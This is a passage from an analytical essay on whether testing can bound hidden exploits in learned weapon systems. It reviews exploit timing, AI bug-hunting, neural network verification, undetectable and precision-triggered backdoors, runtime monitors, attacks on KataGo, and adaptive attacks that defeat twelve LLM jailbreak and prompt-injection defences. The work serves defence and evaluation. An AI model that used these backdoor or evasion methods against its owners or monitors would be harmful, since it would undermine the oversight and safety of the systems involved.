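The attacker's own exploits may also depend on each other. If five patterns of tape all work by hiding the same edge of the turret, whatever stops one may stop them all. The attacker's chance of keeping at least one exploit then falls from 90 to 37 per cent, the same as if it had started with only one.

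### Anderson's three ways out

Anderson considered three ways in which a defender might escape these odds. One is that few bugs matter. If only 1 per cent are critical for security, Paddy, the attacker, will find a useful one about once a century unless he recruits 100 volunteers or trades information with other subversives. Even 100 volunteers would put in only a hundredth of the hours of Brian, the defender, and Brian's chance of knowing what they find would still be 1 per cent. A state laboratory already employs a hundred people who can do this work. The rarity of critical bugs therefore helps the defender of a learned system no more than it helps the defender of Windows.

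A single fix can also remove a whole class of bugs. Anderson's example is the *stack overflow*, in which a program writes more data into a temporary store than the store can hold and overwrites whatever lies beyond it. If half of the critical bugs were stack overflows, a new compiler (the program that turns source code into something a machine can run) might remove them all at once. In the five-flaw example, the attacker's chance of keeping at least one flaw would then drop from 90 to 64 per cent, without any further searching.

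This approach is available for the ordinary code around a learned model, such as the part that reads camera files, but mostly not for the model itself, because retraining on one disguise may leave a similar one working. Engineers may do better by changing what the weapon senses. A drone that attacks only when both a thermal camera and an ordinary one detect a target would probably defeat many patterns of tape and paint at once, until the enemy began searching for something that fools both.

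The last is to make the security-critical part of the system small enough that testers can find all its bugs. If a part is so small and simple that a tester would meet each of its bugs on average once in a million hours, the probability that Brian misses any given bug in his ten million hours of testing is e^(−10), or about one in 22,000. Anderson doubted that software companies would do this, because it would make it harder for developers to write applications for their platforms, but an army buying weapons can insist on it.

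Engineers can't isolate a small part of a vision model and search it for flaws. But the drone can also have a program that prevents the warhead from arming outside a fixed area or without an operator's consent, and that program can be small enough to search. It won't stop the drone from misclassifying a tank as a tractor, but it can limit what the drone does after a mistake.

### Whether to use an exploit or wait

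An enemy who has an exploit still has to decide when to use it. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) models this choice for someone who has a secret way into a rival's computers and knows the current stakes but only the probabilities of future ones.

Two probabilities describe the exploit. *Stealth*, S, is the chance that it will still work next year if the holder uses it now. *Persistence*, P, is the chance that it will still work next year if the holder leaves it alone. The best policy is to pick a threshold and use the exploit only when the stakes reach it. If c is the chance that the stakes reach the threshold in a given year, G is the average gain when they do, and w is a discount for gains that come a year later, the exploit is worth

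V = c × G ÷ [(1 − w × P) + c × w × (P − S)]

Axelrod and Iliev let a die decide the stakes each year, from 1 to 6, and set w at 0.9. For an exploit with a persistence of 0.9 and a stealth of 0.45:

- Using it whatever the stakes is worth 5.88.
- Using it only on a 3 or higher is worth 6.52, the best result.
- Saving it for a 6 is worth 3.88.

If persistence is only 0.3 and stealth is again half of that, the holder does best to use the exploit at once, however low the stakes, because it probably won't work next year.

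Stakes in international affairs are much less even than the faces of a die. Axelrod and Iliev also considered stakes of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. With these stakes and the same persistence of 0.9, the formula gives a higher best threshold of 16, so the holder waits for a roll of 5 or 6.

So an attacker does better to wait when using the exploit would reveal it, when an unused exploit is likely to stay usable, and when a few rare occasions matter far more than the rest. An exploit against the attack drone could easily meet all three conditions. The first time a column of taped-up tanks drives past the drones unharmed, the owner has the footage and can start working out why. If the only danger to an unused exploit is that outsiders will find it, the RAND figure suggests a persistence of about 0.94. And the stakes are far higher in a war than in peacetime. Axelrod and Iliev warn defenders against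 judging their vulnerability by what happens when stakes are low or moderate. A sensible enemy would not have used an exploit during a weapon's years of peacetime service, so the absence of attacks in those years doesn't show that no exploit exists.

Axelrod and Iliev applied their model to real cases. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant, relied on four zero-days, so it was unlikely to remain usable for long. It also hid its effects well enough to escape detection for 17 months. Under the model, its makers should have used it promptly, and they did. In 2010, China halted exports of rare earths, metals that electronics makers need, during a dispute with Japan over a fishing boat. China could have kept this option for years, but its use was plain to see, and the importing countries began developing other supplies. Axelrod and Iliev think China should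 have saved it for something bigger. They assigned the stealth and persistence in each case after the event, so the cases illustrate the model without really testing it.

Institutions have their own reasons to hoard exploits. Anderson imagined a US intelligence agency that discovers a new exploit in Windows. It could report the exploit and protect 250 million Americans, or keep quiet and spy on twice as many Europeans and Japanese. The agency gets credit for its successful operations abroad, while its superiors will probably never hear of successful foreign operations against Americans.

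The owner of a weapon can influence how long exploits persist. Regular retraining might remove some exploits unknown to the owner. An enemy who expects this has less reason to wait and may use an exploit in a minor incident, where it does less damage and the owner can learn from it. However, each retraining also makes earlier test results less relevant.

### AI joins both searches

In 2026, AI made flaws in software much easier to find. *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (Krebs, 2026) reports that the number of flaws Microsoft fixed in October was well above September's record of nearly 1,000, which was already about ten times the usual monthly number. Microsoft credited language models with finding so many. *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (Krebs, 2026) reports that by November the company had issued more than 5,100 fixes that year. A year earlier,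 it had averaged about 100 a month.

Attackers can use such tools too. Anderson's model gives some idea of what happens when both sides search faster. If AI makes each hour of searching as productive as s hours without it, Paddy finds s bugs a year, and each stays unknown to Brian with probability e^(−s/100). The last column of this table assumes that Brian fixes only one in eight of the bugs he finds.

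| Speed-up for both sides | Paddy's bugs that still work after a year, if Brian fixes all he finds | The same, if Brian fixes one in eight |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 |
| 10 times | 9 | 10 |
| 100 times | 37 | 92 |
| 1,000 times | 0.05 | 875 |

When both sides search faster, Paddy gains at first, because Brian has still found only a small share of the bugs. Beyond a speed-up of 100, Brian has found so many that Paddy's stock of bugs unknown to Brian starts to shrink, though it falls below its starting level only when the speed-up passes about 650. The exact figures depend on Anderson's invented numbers, but the rise and fall will appear wherever the defender starts out having found only a small share of the flaws. If only Brian gets the tool, he gains immediately. A hundredfold speed-up for him cuts Paddy's stock from one bug to an average of 0.37.

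The last column shows how much depends on repairs. Paddy can still exploit a flaw that Brian has found but not fixed.

The one-in-eight figure comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started in April 2026 to give partner organisations access to its Mythos model to look for flaws in critical software. Anthropic (2026) reported on its dashboard that by 2 November the project had produced 37,966 candidate flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic had sent 5,087 reports to the volunteers and companies who maintain the software, and they had patched 629 of the flaws.

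Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports a lower figure of 217 fixes, from an analysis by the security firm VulnCheck. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, attributes the difference to VulnCheck counting only the entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, while Anthropic counts every flaw for which a patch has since appeared. Cornelißen also points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, and that the dashboard omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft find and quietly fix in their own products. By either count, far fewer flaws have been fixed than found.

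The bottleneck is people's capacity to check the reported flaws. Anthropic acknowledged in an October announcement, quoted by Poireault, that its human capacity to check findings was holding it back. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used download tool curl, looked into 34 of the reports he had received and found that 19 described no vulnerability and six described real but minor ones. In 2001, Anderson had joked that Brian would send so many bug reports that Microsoft would set its mail program to delete them. According to Cornelißen, curl began accepting reports of low and medium severity only as public posts in October 2026 because of an "avalanche" of submissions.

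Attackers' tools also produce false alarms, but an attacker needs only a few findings that work and can discard the rest. An attacker also doesn't have to write patches that break nothing else. Patching is harder for a weapon's owner than for Microsoft, because a change to a fielded weapon may require new safety and performance tests before troops can use it.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) listed 442 published flaws that Anthropic had found. VulnCheck knew of attacks using only two of them and drew a reassuring conclusion. Similarly, Krebs quoted a security manager who had counted just 26 Microsoft flaws so far that year in the US government's catalogue of flaws that attackers have exploited. These counts are decent evidence about criminals but poor evidence about a state that is saving its exploits for a war. On Axelrod and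 Iliev's model, someone who steals credit card numbers faces much the same stakes every day and should use an exploit at once.

Faster searching should also make flaws harder to keep secret. Between September and November, duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from two to about 1,670, which VulnCheck took as a sign that others were finding the same flaws while the reports sat in a queue. Duplicates now make up about 23 per cent of entries, roughly twice the overall rate in *Taking Stock*. The comparison is shaky because some duplicates may be the same AI tool reporting one flaw twice. Herr and colleagues withdrew their first, higher estimates for Chrome and Firefox after discovering that they had counted automatic duplicates of this kind.

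Anthropic expects more rediscovery. Under the new policy in its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), developers will have 30 days instead of 90 to fix a serious flaw before the company publishes it, and 45 days for other flaws. The reason, according to Zorz's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026), is that AI has made it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw. When RAND collected its data, the chance of that happening within 90 days was below 1 per cent.

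Axelrod and Iliev predicted that more bug-hunting would lower the persistence of exploits and lead their holders to use them sooner. That may now be happening with exploits against Windows and open-source software, which anyone can scan, but far fewer people can search a weapon's private code or trained model. If only the owner's testers and a state with a stolen copy are looking, more bug-hunting elsewhere does little to shorten the life of that state's exploits.

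## Formal proofs: what they can bound and what they leave out

Testers try one input at a time, and an enemy with more time may try something they missed. A mathematical proof can cover every input in a defined set. If engineers prove that no input in the set makes the drone's program fail, then the set contains no exploit, no matter how long the enemy searched or what designs it stole. Such proofs are the most serious objection to the claim that peacetime work cannot bound undisclosed exploits, and for some sets of inputs the objection succeeds.

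### How a verifier checks every input at once

In *neural network verification*, a program called a verifier tries to prove that a trained network has a stated property for every input in a stated set.

Suppose a toy network takes the brightness of two pixels, a and b, each between 0 and 1, and reports a tank whenever 2a − b is above zero. In one picture of a tank, a is 0.5 and b is 0.2. If an enemy can change each value by up to 0.1, then a lies between 0.4 and 0.6, b between 0.1 and 0.3, and 2a − b between 0.5 and 1.1. The result is always positive, so none of the infinitely many possible changes can hide the tank. If the enemy can change each value by up to 0.3, the result can fall to −0.1, and the verifier finds an exploit at a = 0.2 and b = 0.5.

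In a real network, the verifier passes such ranges from layer to layer. They grow too wide because the verifier allows for combinations of values that can't occur together. If the final range doesn't settle the question, the verifier splits the problem into smaller ones and tries again until it finds a proof or a counterexample, or runs out of time.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports the latest results of an annual competition for verifiers. Verifiers did best on small networks with few inputs. One set of problems involves 45 networks of 300 neurons each, which use five numbers to advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. These problems originally took seconds to days to solve, but in 2026 three verifiers settled all 186 within about two minutes each, proving 139 and finding counterexamples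 to 47. Other problems concern control networks with two to six inputs. The proofs for these cover the whole permitted range of states, so the owner of such a network can rule out an entire class of undisclosed exploits.

Network size is less of an obstacle to verification than it was. The winning verifier proved all 18 properties set for an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but each property covered only small changes to a single picture. In a set of 45 traffic-sign problems, no verifier proved any, and the winner found counterexamples in 36.

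### Certified robustness by adding noise

*Randomised smoothing* gives a similar guarantee for much larger networks. The system makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and takes the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no change to the picture smaller than a certain size can alter that answer. When there are two possible answers, this size, the *certified radius*, is

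R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the strength of the noise and p is the probability that a noisy copy gets the leading answer. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean below which a share p of a bell curve lies. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each brightness value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Suppose σ is 0.5 and 97.7 per cent of noisy copies come out as "tank". Φ⁻¹(0.977) is about 2, so the certified radius is 1.0. Cohen and colleagues note that a change of that size could alter one pixel by the full 255 brightness steps, 100 pixels by 25 steps each, or 1,000 pixels by 8.

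The method works because a small change to the picture shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the new cloud mostly overlaps the old one. After a change of size d, the share of "tank" answers is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ) for any network. In the example, a change of 0.5 leaves at least 84 per cent. A change of 1.0 could bring the share down to 50 per cent, which is no longer a majority.

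The owner can only estimate p by sampling, but the enemy can't bias the sample because the system generates the noise itself. With tape and netting, by contrast, the enemy can make an unlucky pattern more common. If the system classifies all 10,000 noisy copies as "tank", the owner can be 99.9 per cent confident that p is at least 99.93 per cent, which gives a radius of about 1.6.

Researchers report *certified accuracy*, the share of test pictures that a system is guaranteed to classify correctly under any change within a given distance. The first three rows below come from Ladner and colleagues. The others come from *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) and describe a 305-million-parameter classifier that receives each picture after a 552-million-parameter program has removed most of the noise.

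| Test pictures | Permitted change | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (tiny pictures, 10 classes) | every value by up to 2 of 255 steps | 84% | 66% |
| CIFAR-10 | every value by up to 8 of 255 steps | 57% | 35% |
| TinyImageNet (small pictures, 200 classes) | every value by up to 1 of 255 steps | 41% | 28% |
| ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 classes) | radius 0.5 | 74% | 64% |
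| ImageNet | radius 1.0 | 74% | 52% |
| ImageNet, with stronger noise | radius 2.0 | 56% | 24% |

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues reached 49 per cent on ImageNet at radius 0.5 and 37 per cent at radius 1.0, so results have improved steadily. The guarantee still lowers accuracy. According to *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), the same type of classifier gets 88.6 per cent of ImageNet pictures right when nobody adds noise. Certification also takes time. Sun and colleagues needed an average of 14 seconds on a desktop graphics card to certify one picture by standard smoothing.

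These figures give an upper limit on harm from unknown exploits. At radius 1.0, an enemy could make the ImageNet system fail on at most about 48 per cent of pictures like those in the test set, whatever it had discovered in secret. That is a loose limit for a weapon and, like the limits from random trials, it assumes that the enemy can't change the mix of scenes.

### Attacks outside the certificate

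A strip of tape can easily fall outside the certified radius. If it covers 100 pixels and changes each by 100 of the 255 brightness steps, the size of the change is about 3.9, although the tape covers only 0.2 per cent of a typical ImageNet picture. A change beyond the radius won't necessarily cause an error, but Cohen and colleagues proved that the votes of the noisy copies can't justify a larger radius, because some network would produce the same votes and still fail beyond the certified one.

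Verifiers can handle other changes if someone describes them mathematically. In one set of 100 competition problems about the movements of an indoor camera, the best verifiers proved 93. The movements were on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre, or one four-thousandth of a degree, and a drone in flight shakes far more than that. Someone also has to describe the changes before the proof can begin, so a proof about a camera, like a test plan, usually leaves out attacks that the owner hasn't imagined.

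The property being proved can also be wrong. The competition includes a small object detector that draws boxes around what it finds. A proof about it only has to show that at least one box still identifies the original object with enough confidence. A drone with the same guarantee could report a dozen nonexistent tanks along with the real one without violating the guarantee.

Most proofs also assume that the network calculates with perfect precision, but real computers round their numbers. With 32-bit numbers, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes to 0 because the computer can't store 2²⁴ + 1. With 64-bit numbers, it comes to 1. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) showed that such errors can invalidate a verifier's guarantee. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) hid a similar sum in a network that reads handwritten digits and used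 its result to switch on a backdoor. The network got 98 per cent of digits right at one precision and 0.1 per cent at the other.

They also built versions that respond to the order in which a computer adds numbers. On one graphics card, a version failed when it processed one picture at a time but worked normally when it processed ten. Every verifier they tried missed the precision backdoor and the hardest of the ordering backdoors. An owner can close this gap by fixing the exact hardware and order of operations and verifying that setup, or by using arithmetic with predictable rounding. This is feasible for a weapon with a standard computer on board, though each hardware upgrade would require new proofs.

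Verifiers also have bugs. In the 2026 competition, the organisers counted one wrong or unsupported answer against the winner and 94 against the fourth-placed entry. They hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

Finally, these proofs start from the numbers the network receives, and a laser that dazzles the camera acts before that point. If an intruder replaces the network's parameters after verification, the proof remains valid only for the original network, which is no longer the one in use.

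### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that a malicious supplier can plant a backdoor in a network before delivery and that no efficient test will reveal it. An efficient test is one whose running time does not grow explosively with the size of the network.

One of their methods uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a private key can produce but anyone can check. The supplier adds a component that checks whether tiny details of the input, such as the last digits of the pixel values, form a valid signature on the rest. If they do, the network gives the answer the supplier wants. Unless they can break the signature scheme, an owner who can only run the network can't find any input on which it differs from the honest version. Seeing inputs that trigger the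 backdoor doesn't help the owner make new ones. But an owner who can examine the network's insides might notice the added component.

In another method, the supplier uses the agreed training procedure and data but secretly chooses the random numbers that the procedure needs. Even an owner who inspects every parameter, all the training data and the random numbers can't tell the resulting network from an honestly trained one much better than by guessing. Every efficient test therefore has a sensitivity barely above its false-alarm rate.

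This proof rests on assumptions that cryptographers believe but have not proved. For one type of network, called random Fourier features, it assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. For a simple network with one hidden layer, it assumes that nobody can efficiently find a *planted clique*, a group of mutually connected points hidden among randomly connected ones. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether the method extends to other popular training procedures, so they have not shown that someone could hide such a backdoor in a modern vision model from an owner who can inspect it.

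The result also does not apply to ordinary flaws, because it requires a dishonest trainer, or at least someone who controls the trainer's random numbers. If a model has an accidental flaw that makes it mistake a taped-up tank for a tractor, nobody has used cryptography to hide that flaw, and a red team may well find it.

The result also limits certification. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that a supplier could use any training procedure open to such a backdoor to produce a network that looks robust, although every input can be slightly changed to defeat it. A correct proof of robustness would still hold, so a reliable verifier would refuse to certify the backdoored network. But if an efficient verifier regularly certified honest networks from the same procedure, someone could use its answers to tell the two kinds apart, which is assumed to be impossible. An efficient, reliable verifier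 must therefore fail to certify most of the honest networks too.

An attacker who can only poison the training data has less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors whose secret rule reaches the model only through the labels on poisoned examples. The attacker can install such a rule only if training can learn it from those labels, in which case a defender with as many labelled examples can recover it by training on them. In tests on four language models, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction.

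Kaneko's result is useful against doctored battlefield footage, but mostly after the footage has been used. The defender needs representative examples of the trigger and may have none before a war. The result covers reconstructing the rule from those examples, not detecting that a backdoor exists.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes methods that remove any backdoor a model may have without first checking for one, and compares this to washing hands without first checking for germs.

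Their simplest example is a program that adds two numbers, keeps the remainder after division by some fixed number, and gives wrong answers for 15 per cent of inputs. To compute x + u + y − u, which equals x + y, the user picks a random number u and has the program work out x + u and y − u, then add the results. All three sums are correct about 61 per cent of the time. Repeating this with fresh values of u and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely. Even if an enemy chose x and y because the program fails on them, the program now works on random inputs the enemy didn't choose.

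The paper extends this idea to learned models. Its guarantees require no trust in the supplier, but they hold only if the true answers follow a suitable mathematical pattern, such as coming close to a linear function or a polynomial. A formula that predicts fuel use might meet this condition. Nobody knows a comparable pattern for whether a picture shows a tank, so there is no way to replace one picture with a few random ones and work back to the answer.

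Randomised smoothing also queries the model on altered inputs, but it is not a substitute because those inputs all lie close to the original, and a malicious supplier can corrupt the model's answers throughout that neighbourhood. The smoothed answer is then certified as stable even though it is wrong. Noise can neutralise some backdoors, but the 2022 paper found that this depends on knowing how large the trigger's changes to the input are.

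An army can also control the training by supplying the random numbers itself and checking that the supplier followed the agreed procedure. The supplier then can't plant a backdoor by choosing those numbers. Such checks are expensive, and they don't help much when the army is also paying the supplier to design the procedure. A little extra training afterwards may not help either, since the signature-based backdoors can survive it.

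### Confining the learned part

*Runtime assurance* leaves the learned component unproved and limits what that component can do. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a common design called Simplex. When a monitor detects an imminent breach of a safety limit, a switch gives control to a simple backup. In Auto GCAS, a system that stops aircraft from flying into the ground, the backup is a preset roll and pull-up.

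*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) describes a monitor that repeatedly calculates everywhere a vehicle could be in the next few moments. If that region touches an obstacle or anywhere another vehicle could be, the backup takes over.

A safety proof can bound harm from an exploit that nobody on the owner's side knows about. If the proof allows the learned part of the system to issue any command, it already covers the worst command an exploit could cause. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, proved safety without using any information about the controllers' internals. In their case study, groups of F-16s under neural-network control avoided collisions even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands.

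The monitor must be able to check the limit without relying on the part it is supposed to restrain. For the attack drone, that works for some harms and not for others:

| Harm | Can a simple monitor bound it? | Condition or obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Flying into the ground | Yes | Needs a reliable altitude and map |
| Arming outside an approved area | Yes | Needs a position the enemy can't forge |
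| Arming without an operator's consent | Yes | Needs a secure link and an operator who isn't misled |
| Taking a tank for a tractor | No | The monitor would have to recognise tanks itself |
| Attacking a civilian lorry in the approved area | No | Limits on area and consent reduce the exposure, but don't identify the target |

If the drone gets its position from GPS alone, an enemy who fakes the signal can move the approved area. An intruder who can alter the monitor can remove the approved area. Both are reasons to keep the monitor small, separate from the learned software, and equipped with its own sensors.

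Designers must also decide when the monitor should switch from the learned part to the backup. If it switches too late, the backup can't recover, and if it switches too early, the learned part hardly ever flies the drone. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) notes that engineers have to design a new switching rule for each use. Even so, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends such safety limits as a practical complement where realistic learned systems can't be completely verified.

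An enemy may also benefit from the backup. If a pattern of netting makes the drone swerve so sharply that the monitor switches control to the backup, the drone breaks off safely and the tank survives. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, point out that in the traditional design the backup then keeps control permanently. Their version can return control to the learned part, but the same netting could trip the monitor again. The owner would have a firm limit on where the drones can do damage, but no limit on how many missions the enemy can make them abandon.

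## Laboratory experiments: trained systems attacked after passing their tests

Proofs of robustness to attack work for small networks and narrow sets of inputs. Owners have to test most learned systems by trying attacks and seeing whether any succeed. Several research groups have measured how reliable such tests are by taking systems that had passed them and designing new attacks for each one.

### The Go program that lost to a weak player

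In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones to surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo, a free Go program released in 2019, learned by playing against itself. Before each move, it searches through possible continuations. Its developers measure this search in *visits*, roughly one for each position the program examines. At 4,096 visits per move, KataGo plays much better than the best humans.

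Go programs should be relatively easy to test. The rules limit the moves available each turn, and KataGo trains entirely against an opponent that is trying to win. Professionals and enthusiasts had also practiced against it for years.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program purely to beat KataGo. The program played a frozen copy of KataGo repeatedly and learned only from its own side of the games. It could feed any position to KataGo's network and see the output, but it couldn't read the network's parameters.

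The attacker first succeeded by tricking KataGo, which was playing without search, into ending the game while behind on points. The attacker won 99.9 per cent of games this way, and training it took 0.13 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then wrote a rule to block the trick, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched program.

A tester who stopped there would have recorded one flaw and its fix. Wang and colleagues trained another attacker against the patched version, and it found a different flaw. KataGo misjudges some large ring-shaped groups of stones, so the attacker lures it into building one and then captures the whole group. Against the patched program, this attacker won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search and 95.7 per cent of games when it used 4,096 visits. Against the unpatched program, it won 97.3 per cent of games at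 4,096 visits and 72 per cent of 50 games at ten million visits, where one move takes over an hour on high-end home hardware. Training the attacker took about 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo.

The attacker is bad at Go, and human amateurs beat it. In the games KataGo lost to it, KataGo typically estimated its own chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture. An owner who relied on that estimate to detect the attack would have noticed it too late.

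As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either flaw before. Large rings are rare in ordinary games, so years of play had hardly tested how the systems handle them. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the attack from the game records and, without computer help, won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The same player even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would practically never lose.

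### Three attempts to defend it

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. The original attacker later won none of 50 games against a version trained this way. If those games had been a random sample of what the program would face, the result would have implied a failure rate below about 6 per cent. Wang and colleagues then gave the attacker more training against the new versions, and it won 47 per cent of 400 games at 4,096 visits.

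Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, followed this up by attacking three kinds of defence:

| Defence | Games won by an earlier attacker | Games won by an attacker trained afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Training on hand-picked attack positions | 0% | 92% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | a few per cent | 81% at 512 visits |
| A different type of network, the vision transformer | 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits |

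The version of KataGo in the first row, from the end of 2023, never lost to the original attacker. The adapted attacker used a slight variation on the old ring strategy, and the adaptation took 8 per cent of the computing effort spent on the defence. Another attacker exploited a flaw unrelated to rings and won 91 per cent of games at 512 visits. KataGo's developer added examples of both attacks to the training, but Tseng and colleagues trained another ring attacker that won 56 per cent of games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 visits.

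The second defence alternated between training a defender until it reliably beat the current attacker and training the attacker against the improved defender. After nine rounds, the final defender beat the attackers from the first eight. Tseng and colleagues then trained a fresh attacker that had never played any of the intermediate defenders. Its training took less than 5 per cent of the computing used to train the final defender, yet it won 81 per cent of games against that defender at 512 visits, well above the 64 visits at which Tseng and colleagues consider KataGo superhuman.

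In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research, KataGo's developer explained why nine rounds weren't enough. Fights around a ring differ in the size of the ring, what lies inside it, how firmly its stones connect and many other details, which combine in an enormous number of ways. Any one attacker will probably find one or two flaws, more or less arbitrarily, and exploit them without discovering the many others. Anderson's Paddy and Brian had the same problem with a million bugs. KataGo's flaws are at least similar to each other, and a human who understands one can easily avoid the rest, but the program's training on one flaw didn't carry over to the next.

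In this arms race, the defender also used 18 times as much computing to find the attacks as to train against them. An owner who tests this way has to search again in every round, while an enemy needs only one successful search.

More search by the defender often weakened the attacks, though. The fresh attacker that won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits won only 4 per cent at 4,096, and further training didn't help it. A second fresh attacker also failed against heavy search. The win rate of the adapted attacker in the table's first row fell from 92 to 65 per cent at 4,096 visits. But the attacker from the ninth round, which had used 26 per cent as much computing effort as the defender, still won 42 per cent of games at 65,536 visits. Nine rounds of training and heavy search made KataGo much harder to beat, but it remained vulnerable. A system that must identify a vehicle in a fraction of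 a second may not have time for that search.

Tseng and colleagues tested the third defence because KataGo's developer had suggested that the weakness might come from its type of network, which builds up its view of the board from small patches. They trained a different type, a vision transformer, to the level of the top human players, and a retrained ring attacker beat it too. This leaves training through games against itself as a likely cause.

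KataGo itself switched to transformers in 2026. According to its training log, the first official release that supports them came out on 29 July, and transformers have generated its training games since about the end of August. They are stronger and more efficient than all earlier models, according to the log, but it has no results on ring attacks, and nobody seems to have published an attack on them. Tseng and colleagues' experiment with a different transformer is a reason not to assume that the switch fixed the weakness.

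### Defences broken after publication

Researchers who defend image classifiers learned about adaptive attacks earlier. *On Adaptive Attacks* (2020) describes how inventors commonly tested a defence only against fixed, fairly weak attacks, and others promptly broke it with a stronger one. A 2017 study found that almost no inventors had tried adaptive attacks on their own defences. By 2018 a third had, and by 2020 nearly all did.

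Adaptive attacks improved testing but still missed weaknesses. *On Adaptive Attacks* examined 13 defences from leading conferences and got round all of them, even though their inventors had already tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked against all 13, so a standard set of attacks would have missed some of the weaknesses.

Researchers then built new defences for language models and, for a while, tested them in the old way. These defences deal with two problems. In a *jailbreak*, a user gets a model to do something its developer has forbidden. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in material the model will read, such as an email, and the model follows them instead of the user's.

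In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025, accepted at USENIX Security 2026), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences. Most of the defences' inventors had reported attack success rates near zero. The team chose attacks to suit each defence and used programs to refine them step by step based on the defended system's responses.

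| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off the text that the model should trust | over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | over 95% |
| RPO | Adds an instruction tuned against earlier attacks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 100% |
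| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen text with a separate program | over 90% |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate program | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text stops a model from repeating a secret key | every case |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

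Where both figures are available, attacks succeeded far less often in fixed tests than when the attacker adapted to the defence. A standard set of attacks succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2 per cent against MetaSecAlign. If a dozen defences get nearly the same excellent score on a fixed test and all later fail, that score is very weak evidence of how a defence will perform against an adaptive attacker.

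Nasr and colleagues also held a competition in which more than 500 people attacked the defences. On a selected set of cases, the people collectively succeeded every time, while an automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time. A red team using only the automated search would have had a test sensitivity of 69 per cent for weaknesses that people could find, and no way of knowing about the other 31 per cent.

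The success rates can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues tested them on different tasks. They also allowed themselves plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much computing that would take. They chose well-known defences, so the failure of all 12 is not an estimate of how often defences in general fail. They still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

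*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that an attack success rate depends on the attackers' goals and resources and on what counts as success. Two rates that differ in these respects often can't show which system is safer. Spotlighting's rates of 1 per cent and 95 per cent are both correct, because the first is for a fixed list of attacks and the second is for attackers who adapt to the defence. A weapon's owner needs to know the rate for adaptive attackers, which a conventional test doesn't measure.

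### The same system under a harder test

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, changed the test but kept the system the same. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, is about *agents*, which are AI systems that can act for a user, for example by sending emails or running programs. *Agent hijacking* is a prompt injection that makes the agent do something harmful.

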